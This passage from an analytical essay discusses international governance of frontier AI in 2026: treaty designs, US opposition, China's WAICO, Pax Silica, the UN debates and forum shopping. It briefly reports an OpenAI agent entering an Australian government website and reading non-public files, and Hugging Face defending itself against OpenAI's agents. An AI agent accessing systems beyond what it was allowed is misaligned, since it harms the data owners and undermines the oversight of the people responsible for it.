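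Bloc voting with a bloc of about this size seems the fairest way to decide on inspections, since the leaders could not stop an inspection alone and the majority could not order one for political reasons. For withdrawing access, it might be better to require a vote to cut a country off than a vote to protect it, so that the clinics would keep running if members disagreed.

### Would one body spread power or concentrate it?

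Supporters of a single institution cite how concentrated decisions about AI already are. Accascina points out that the White House alone decided in June who could use Anthropic's strongest model, though the technology affects people everywhere. A body in which 100 governments had a vote would be slower and clumsier, but it would give the 99 besides the United States some influence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* makes a similar case for states that cannot compete in a race to build advanced AI but would suffer from accidents it caused.

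A single body could also save small countries money and effort. A ministry with two AI specialists can follow the standards and attend the meetings of one body, but not of seven. Companies could not choose the most lenient of several forums.

The opposing argument is that such a treaty could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Several companies in two countries now compete, and a customer who distrusts one can go to another. If a treaty banned frontier research everywhere except in one consortium, that consortium would have no competitors, and the concentration index for frontier developers would reach its maximum of 10,000. A coup, a theft or a corrupt director could then affect the whole world. The MAGIC proposal accepts that security may require narrow participation in the most advanced research, so most members would have to observe a moratorium on work they could not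 see. Chidambaram wanted a single UN regulator but warned that no person or organisation should be able to endanger humanity's future, and suggested dividing authority as Switzerland does among its seven-member government.

The United States proposed something like MAGIC for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own programme and trust an organisation in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them.

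That difference is probably the best guide for AI. A body that inspects laboratories and publishes what it finds takes some power from companies and their home governments without being able to build anything dangerous, while one that also owns the only frontier models takes and keeps far more power. Ho and colleagues give these jobs to separate institutions, though they allow that some could merge. Separate institutions cost more, but a government that captured the standards body would not automatically control access to the models.

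*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) notes that some scholars would rely on coordinating committees, global standards and existing international law instead of a central body. Governance is becoming less centralised, though not for the reasons those scholars gave. Besides the UN's bodies, there is now a Chinese-led organisation with 38 countries, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026). A single institution would have to replace or absorb the others.

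### Binding companies through their home states

A treaty binds states, so it would affect companies only through national law. Treaties normally work this way. The IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants because governments have agreed to let it in, and airlines follow international safety standards because national regulators enforce them.

The seabed regime is the closest parallel. Each mining company needs a state to sponsor it, and in 2011 an international tribunal advised that sponsoring states must take reasonable care to make their companies comply. The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor countries, because otherwise companies might register wherever supervision was weakest. An AI treaty could likewise make each home state responsible for its developers and hold all states to the same standard, so that developers would have less reason to move to states with weak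 supervision.

In principle this should be easier for AI than for shipping or banking, because two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly one of them can act. But those governments would have to use their power against companies they want to succeed. A home state might pass the required law and then enforce it leniently, and foreign inspectors could find the leniency hard to prove.

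The companies prefer a lighter arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body with a majority-independent board, which developers would pay for and the US government would oversee. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, but it was unclear how an American body could make Chinese developers take part. Other countries would benefit from safer models but would not gain a vote.

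Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, he proposes an international standard-setting organisation modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance. Bank regulators, for example, agree on common rules without a treaty. Each country then writes the rules into its own law, and banks comply because they want to do business in the main financial centres.

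Countries without frontier developers can also trade market access for restraint. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, describes a proposal for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. If those markets brought a developer $5 billion a year and the tests cost it $200 million, it would almost certainly agree, whatever its home government thought of the treaty.

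Market pressure, unlike a treaty, also reaches companies whose home states never sign. It is weakest against open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away has few sales to lose and anyone can download a copy from abroad. The buyers could still require tests before a hospital or ministry used the model, but they could not keep it out of the country.

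## Great-power opposition and rival organisations

Most of the proposed treaty bodies would achieve little without the United States and China. The US government rejects global governance of AI on principle. The Chinese government says the UN should lead it, but is also setting up its own organisation. The United States has brought its partners together in a separate organisation.

### Why the United States refuses

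Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He returned on 23 September 2026 and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The second statement goes further because it presents even powerless talks, such as the Global Dialogue, as a possible first step towards control.

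His main argument, based on sovereignty, is that other countries should regulate AI for their own people, just as Americans elect representatives to make their laws (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). On this view, a global regulator would move decisions from elected politicians to officials whom voters cannot remove.

Kratsios also argues that global rules would slow innovation. In 2025 he warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. A defender of his position could add that countries with different rules can learn from one another's mistakes, while a mistake in a global rule affects everyone. In 2026 he raised a practical objection, that "You cannot govern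 technology you do not understand." He wanted the UN to help governments share good practice and build their own expertise, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

The administration also distrusts the UN itself. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this distrust to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan complained that international bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. Kratsios has also called the fear of existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation", so he sees less need for a global body.

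The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the 2025 speech for its "respectful but firm tone" and agreed that the UN should not dictate American policy. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists the American position on AI alongside the US mission's objections to UN work on human rights, gender and disarmament. If the position on AI is part of a wider opposition to UN work, a better-designed AI proposal might not change many minds in Washington.

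A different American president might support a UN role in governing AI. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and led the drafting of the General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024. CSIS therefore sees the 2025 speech as a sharp break with earlier American policy.

The sovereignty argument is strong against a regulator that could overrule elected parliaments, though no UN body could impose such a regulator on a country with a veto. The argument is much weaker when one country's laboratories affect people in another. On the day of Kratsios's second speech, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. Australia's parliament cannot supervise OpenAI's tests in California.

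Kratsios offers other countries American AI, which he considers the best, in place of global rules. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said that full self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, and that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). According to CSIS, the administration hopes that exports will spread American standards and governance models along with the products. A country that builds its public services on American models accepts many American decisions, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed four months after the speech.

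### Why China supports the UN

At the same Security Council debate in 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, for faster action to share the technology, and for opposition to "unilateralism and protectionism" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", by which he clearly meant American export controls. China's diplomats regularly pair such complaints with promises to help developing countries build AI capability, and warn that governance must not be left to a club of wealthy nations.

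Many developing countries want power over AI to be shared more widely, and some feel strongly about it. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the 2025 debate that Africa had suffered after every major invention, and asked for global governance to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". China was one of the few countries with advanced AI that responded to such appeals by supporting a UN role.

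China's government also has its own reasons. A "non-discriminatory" market for technology would give Chinese companies the advanced chips that the United States withholds. CSIS argues that rules made by international consensus would also reduce American influence, and that China gains soft power whenever the United States does not take part.

So far China has had to give up very little in return, since nothing the UN has adopted on AI binds it. It faced a harder test in September 2026, when 22 leaders called for consideration of a new institution that would help check compliance. China was not among the first signatories. It may have objected to outside inspection of Chinese laboratories, or to joining a European initiative on terms it had not set, but a government that wanted the UN to have real authority over AI could have signed.

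### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. A year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO plans to have its headquarters, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Argentine newspaper Perfil has since reported 38 members.

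Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform where countries can cooperate more deeply on innovation. That description fits anything from an annual conference to a development agency. It leaves out how members would vote, what they would pay and whether any decision would bind them. Tanner and colleagues report no budget or list of members.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016, is one example of how these gaps might be filled. More than 100 countries have joined, including Britain and Germany but not the United States. The most important decisions need 75% of the votes, and China has about 26%, so it can block them alone, much as the United States can at the International Monetary Fund. The bank has nevertheless financed many projects with the World Bank. If WAICO developed in the same way, its members could get real help from an organisation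 that China would partly control.

In helping countries build AI capability, WAICO has plenty of room to complement the UN rather than compete with it. The Global Fund for AI has no money, and a training course in Shanghai takes nothing away from one in Geneva. Chinese universities already do much of the work in the UN-backed training network. If WAICO paid for compute or engineers in countries that the UN cannot afford to help, few of those countries would object to the help coming from WAICO.

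If WAICO's members agreed in Shanghai on common tests for AI models, they would bring to the UN a finished text backed by several dozen votes. The United States and other non-members would have had no part in writing it. Tanner and colleagues see in WAICO an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. China's government could answer this suspicion by publishing WAICO's voting rules and submitting any proposed standards to the Global Dialogue.

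### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica grouping in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Electronics makers need rare earths, which are metals refined mostly in China. Partners sign a non-binding declaration.

Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliated countries took part. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

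Most of these partners have something the chip industry needs. The Netherlands has ASML, Chile and Argentina have lithium, Kazakhstan has metals and Panama has the canal. The Global Fund for AI would choose countries by need, but Pax Silica seems to favour those that can contribute.

The benefits to partners are modest so far. They can coordinate with the United States on supplies and meet American companies. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for money from the Pax Fund, which uses funds that Congress had set aside under a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing. It expects to sign three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. The money is for a digital platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first, and other partners may follow.

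A faster customs system could help Panama earn more from trade, but it would not train anyone to build or test AI. Joining also did not bring better access to American models. The EU and Germany joined during the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and regained access on the same day as everyone else.

### Countries that deal with both sides

Most countries had signed neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the Shanghai agreement by the end of July. It isn't clear whether any country has signed both, but even if none has, Pax Silica's 23 states and WAICO's 29 total 52, which leaves at least 141 of the UN's 193 members outside both.

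Several countries do work with both powers in other ways. Germany joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, in June, and nine days after the summit a German institution helped found the UN-backed training network that Fudan University in Shanghai had prepared. Costa Rica and El Salvador, whose diplomats helped set up and run the Global Dialogue, also joined Pax Silica, although the United States rejects what those talks might lead to.

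Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan went furthest. Three months after joining Pax Silica, their leaders called on UN members to consider the kind of institution that the United States opposes, as did the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Evidently none of them thought that a partnership on chips and minerals obliged them to follow the United States on AI governance, and the United States had no legal ground to object because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding.

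A government with ties to both camps can still get chips from one if the other cuts it off, and it hears about new standards before it has to comply with them. It can also threaten to turn to one camp when negotiating with the other.

### One week in September

Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Debate, the annual speeches by national leaders at the General Assembly. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

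Leaders at the UN General Assembly wanted different things. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of racing ahead without ethical limits while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, promised a global AI hub that would bring together development banks, companies and universities. Trump said the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

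Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued the joint statement of 21 September. The signatories ask for a new institution. They also want companies to test frontier models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but they do not ask anyone to slow AI development.

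Half of the 20 countries are in or near northern and western Europe, including Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, Britain, France, India and Japan were also missing at the launch.

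Støre wanted the G7 and the G20 to take up the idea because he considers them more focused than the UN (InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)). Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but Rwanda is not a member and would have to rely on the African Union's seat.

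Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement is the wrong goal. He argues that societies are losing control of the companies more than of the technology, and that an agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This would be quicker, but it would leave the decisions with the same few governments, and a country whose own laws cannot reach the companies would depend on the EU or the United States to act on its behalf.

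On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry, and so falls under the Council's responsibility for peace and security, which is the basis of its binding powers.

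Members have never agreed that the Council should have a role here. In a December 2025 statement on AI, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised to follow the subject but took no position on governance. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, attributes this caution to divisions among UN members. The September meeting was a briefing, so members made speeches and did not vote. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus (Xinhua's Chinese-language report). His position would rule out binding international rules almost as firmly as the American one.

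The heads of the leading American AI companies asked for more international cooperation than their own government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He proposed common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for states to evaluate models and verify compliance (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

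These proposals could burden the companies, since verification requires giving outsiders access. They could also benefit the companies, because a global standard would apply to Chinese competitors and might resemble the tests that American laboratories already run. Altman also had other ways to make his case. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he attended a White House dinner with Trump and Xi the day after the meeting.

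**The American and Chinese arrangement.** After their leaders' summit, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text still uses "AI", as shown in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints the two texts side by side.

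Neither the United States nor China explained what counts as an incident, how their hotline works or who will use it (VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a notification system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng the weekend before, amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, accidents with autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and that the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead.

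Even a vague channel could be valuable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a military attack. But the announcement doesn't oblige either side to warn anyone else. If the channel had existed in June, Australia would not have learned through it that an OpenAI agent was reading its files.

### How rival forums weaken a universal one

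By the end of 2026 a government that wanted to discuss AI with others had many more places to do so than the UN.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise or do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, companies and civil society | Discuss AI once a year |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries in July, later 38, led by China | Cooperate on innovation |
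| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June, led by the United States | Secure supplies of chips and minerals |
| Call for control | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Support testing, shared incident reports and study of a new institution |
| US–China arrangement | Two governments | Hold talks and report incidents to each other |
| Paris declaration, November | Finland, other governments, researchers and large AI companies | Test the most powerful models and share warnings of serious incidents |

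The last of these comes from *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). At least three of the six arrangements now involve reports of AI incidents. Without a common definition, a break-in that counts as an incident in one might not count in another. A country outside all three could be the last to hear about it. Partly for these reasons, Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a single definition and a shared reporting system.

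Political scientists call it forum shopping when a government that expects to lose in one forum takes the issue to another, where it has more allies or its opponents have no seat. Weaker states do this too. Developing countries moved talks on international tax from the OECD to the UN because they had more votes there. But a powerful state can usually take more with it when it leaves, because it supplies the chips, money or customers that made the talks worthwhile.

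A forum declines gradually as foreign ministries stop attending. Suppose a ministry has two AI specialists who can spend 60 days a year between them on international meetings. If four forums each need 20 days, including preparation, the ministry must skip one. It will probably skip the one that offers the least, and the Global Dialogue has no chips, money or customs platform to offer. The Dialogue's discussions then become less substantive, which gives the next ministry less reason to attend.

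Rival organisations also affect bargaining among the governments that stay in the UN process. A government that can pursue its aims elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave unless the text is weakened, while one with no alternative has to accept what it can get. The UN's preference for consensus makes this threat more effective. CSIS concludes that the American rejection has already made the Global Dialogue considerably less relevant in the near term.

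Small groups can still help a universal forum if they share their results with it. Twenty countries can test an incident-reporting system much faster than 193 can, and if it works, the UN could later open it to everyone. Stubb and Støre left room for this by keeping their statement open to new signatories, but the US–China arrangement has no such provision.

### What poorer countries gain from two suppliers

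A developing country might reasonably prefer rivalry between the United States and China to agreement. If the two agreed on everything about AI, they could set the terms for everyone else, and the UN would have little power to stop them. While they compete, each has a reason to offer developing countries more.

Suppose the United States is willing to give a country up to $12 million a year in training and equipment to have it as a partner. If nobody else is interested, an offer of $2 million may be enough. If China would offer up to $9 million, the United States has to offer slightly more. The competition gains the country about $7 million a year without it having built an AI model or won a vote.

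The same logic applies to quality, not only price. Clément Delangue, the co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. A company with only American suppliers would have responded more slowly.

However, a second bidder raises the price only if it wants the same thing. A country with lithium, a busy port or a large market can expect competing offers. A small island state may be worth $3 million to one power and $1 million to the other, so the lower bid would not improve on the $2 million the state could have had anyway. Countries in this position are often those with the least AI capability.

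States can also withdraw politically motivated offers when the politics change. In 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly to keep the Soviet Union out. They withdrew the offer in July 1956, after Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc and recognised Communist China. Egypt eventually built the dam with Soviet loans and engineers, so a second supplier saved the project, but Egypt then depended on it for spare parts and expertise for years.

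AI could make such dependence harder to avoid. A power that pays for a national data centre may require the country to keep its rival's chips and models out, citing security concerns that are sometimes genuine. Switching later would be expensive, so the rival would have less reason to bid. A government that wants to keep receiving good offers therefore has to refuse exclusive terms in the first contract, when it is most tempted to accept them.
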